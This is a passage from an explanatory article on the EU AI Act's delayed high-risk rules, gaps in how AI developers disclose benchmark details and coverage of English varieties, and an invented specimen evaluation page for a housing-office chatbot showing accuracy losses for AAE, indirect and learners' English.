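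None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates depend on the kind of system.

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

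The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of the listed fields, and medical devices and machinery as examples of the products. A chatbot that explains how to report a leaking tap doesn't obviously fall into either category.

Suppliers also lack detailed instructions for measuring group performance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that a high-risk system which meets official European standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. When that report was last updated, in October 2026, only one of these standards had appeared, and it covered how companies manage quality. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Without such a basis, a supplier might be unable to check its results by ethnicity or disability.

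The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. Leaderboards usually rank these models, but Article 13 covers the high-risk systems that companies may build with them. A company could therefore choose a model based on its score in standard language and find out how it performs for particular groups only after building a product around it.

### What developers publish

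Dhar and colleagues surveyed research on evaluation and drew up sample cards for three popular models, but had trouble finding consistent details. Developers usually named the benchmarks and gave the scores, but didn't always say what each benchmark was meant to measure, which metric they had used or how they had worded the prompts. The details they disclosed were scattered across papers, appendices, blog posts and download pages, often in different terms. Readers need the original wording to check whether a score would hold if the prompts were worded differently, and they often can't find it.

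Results by language are easier to find than results by variety of English, partly because translated benchmarks such as OpenAI's version of MMLU already exist. Speech recognition has a similar gap. Metzger and colleagues surveyed developers' evaluations and found that few covered a range of accents.

Both surveys cover models released by 2025, so they don't show which results Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report for their newest models. Readers can check the reports that accompany those models (called system cards by Anthropic and OpenAI, and model cards by Google). If a report gives scores by language, readers can check whether local people wrote the questions or somebody translated them from English. If it gives a single score for English, they can look for any sign that the evaluators varied the English.

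### A specimen page

The page below is for the housing office. All its figures are invented.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended users | Tenants in one American city who write to the office in English. Many speak AAE or learned English as adults. |
| Task | Answering written questions about rent, repairs and deposits. The model takes no action. |
| Conventions tested | AAE (the main comparison, chosen in advance), indirect requests, formal requests, learners' English |
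| Elicitation | Staff tuned the model's general instructions on 300 separate questions. They added no worked examples and used the same settings for every version, with five runs of each question. |
| Score when staff also reworded the questions | 92.0% |
| Items removed | 60 of 1,060, all before testing. AAE speakers thought the rewrite had changed the answer to 45, and housing staff disagreed about the answer to 15. |
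| Grading | Automatic. People checked 200 correct answers to the plain rewrites and 200 to the AAE versions. The program had wrongly rejected two in each set. |
| Not covered | Other languages, voice messages, AAE combined with indirect requests, tenants who no longer write to the office, and results by race, sex or disability |
| Claim supported | The model answers about 88% of questions like these correctly in standard English. It does worse in AAE and when tenants hint. |

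| Version of the questions | Items | Correct | Loss against plain rewrite, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original standard English | 1,000 | 88.0% | −0.5 (−2.2 to 1.2) |
| Plain rewrite | 1,000 | 87.5% | |
| AAE | 1,000 | 85.0% | 2.5 (0.7 to 4.3) |
| Indirect request | 1,000 | 82.0% | 5.5 (3.4 to 7.6) |
| Formal request | 1,000 | 87.0% | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Learners' English | 200 | 84.5% | 3.0 (−1.6 to 7.6) |

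A reader can learn from the first two lines whose questions the score covers and what the model had to do with them. An office in another city could use the results with some caution, but a company whose AI agent books repairs shouldn't rely on them, since wording can matter much more when a model has to act.

The line on conventions states that AAE was the main comparison from the start. Without that statement, a reader couldn't tell whether the office had tested many conventions and reported only the ones with interesting results.

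The elicitation line separates the tuned instructions, which would benefit every tenant, from the rewording, which no tenant would get. The 92.0% relies on the rewording, so if the office had published that figure alone, it would have overstated accuracy by four points for tenants who write in standard English and by seven for those who write in AAE.

A reader can find a convention effect by starting with the plain rewrite in the second table and looking down the last column. The AAE interval is entirely above zero, so chance and ordinary rewording are unlikely explanations for the loss. If tenants send 2,000 questions in AAE each month, a loss of 2.5 points means about 50 extra wrong answers, with an interval of 14 to 86. Indirect requests cause a larger loss, whatever the tenant's dialect. The office didn't test indirect requests written in AAE, so adding the two losses together would only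 be a guess.

The intervals in the last two rows both include zero, but formal wording probably lowers the score by no more than about two points. The office tested only 200 questions in learners' English, and the loss there could be more than seven points. An office with many tenants who learned English as adults should test more questions written in learners' English.

The line about removed items matters because removals can create or hide an effect. Every row leaves out the 45 questions with disputed rewrites. If the model had answered all 45 correctly in the plain version and wrongly in AAE, the most extreme case, the loss would rise from 25 questions in 1,000 to 70 in 1,045, or 6.7 points. Faulty rewrites would have caused some of those wrong answers, so the real loss is probably much smaller, but a reader should be able to ask for the 45 questions. It also helps to know that the office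 removed them before testing, because after seeing the results it could have dropped the questions that made the model look worst.

The grading check is the weakest part of the page. With two wrong rejections in 200, the true rate for AAE could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. If the rate for the plain rewrites were close to zero, the program's mistakes could account for the whole AAE loss. The office could find out by having people re-mark the answers to only 85 questions: the 55 where the model did better on the plain rewrite and the 30 where it did better in AAE.

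The coalition would probably find the list of groups not covered too long, but the list keeps a buyer from taking the page as evidence of equal service by race or disability. The AAE row measures how the model handles a way of writing that some Black tenants never use with the office.

The claim at the bottom is narrower than "the model answers 92% of housing questions correctly", and a buyer can check each part of it against the table. On an EvalCard, the same test could appear as one row with the language "en" and a score of 88.0. That entry would be accurate, but the buyer would see the AAE and indirect-request results only if the office chose to add a footnote.
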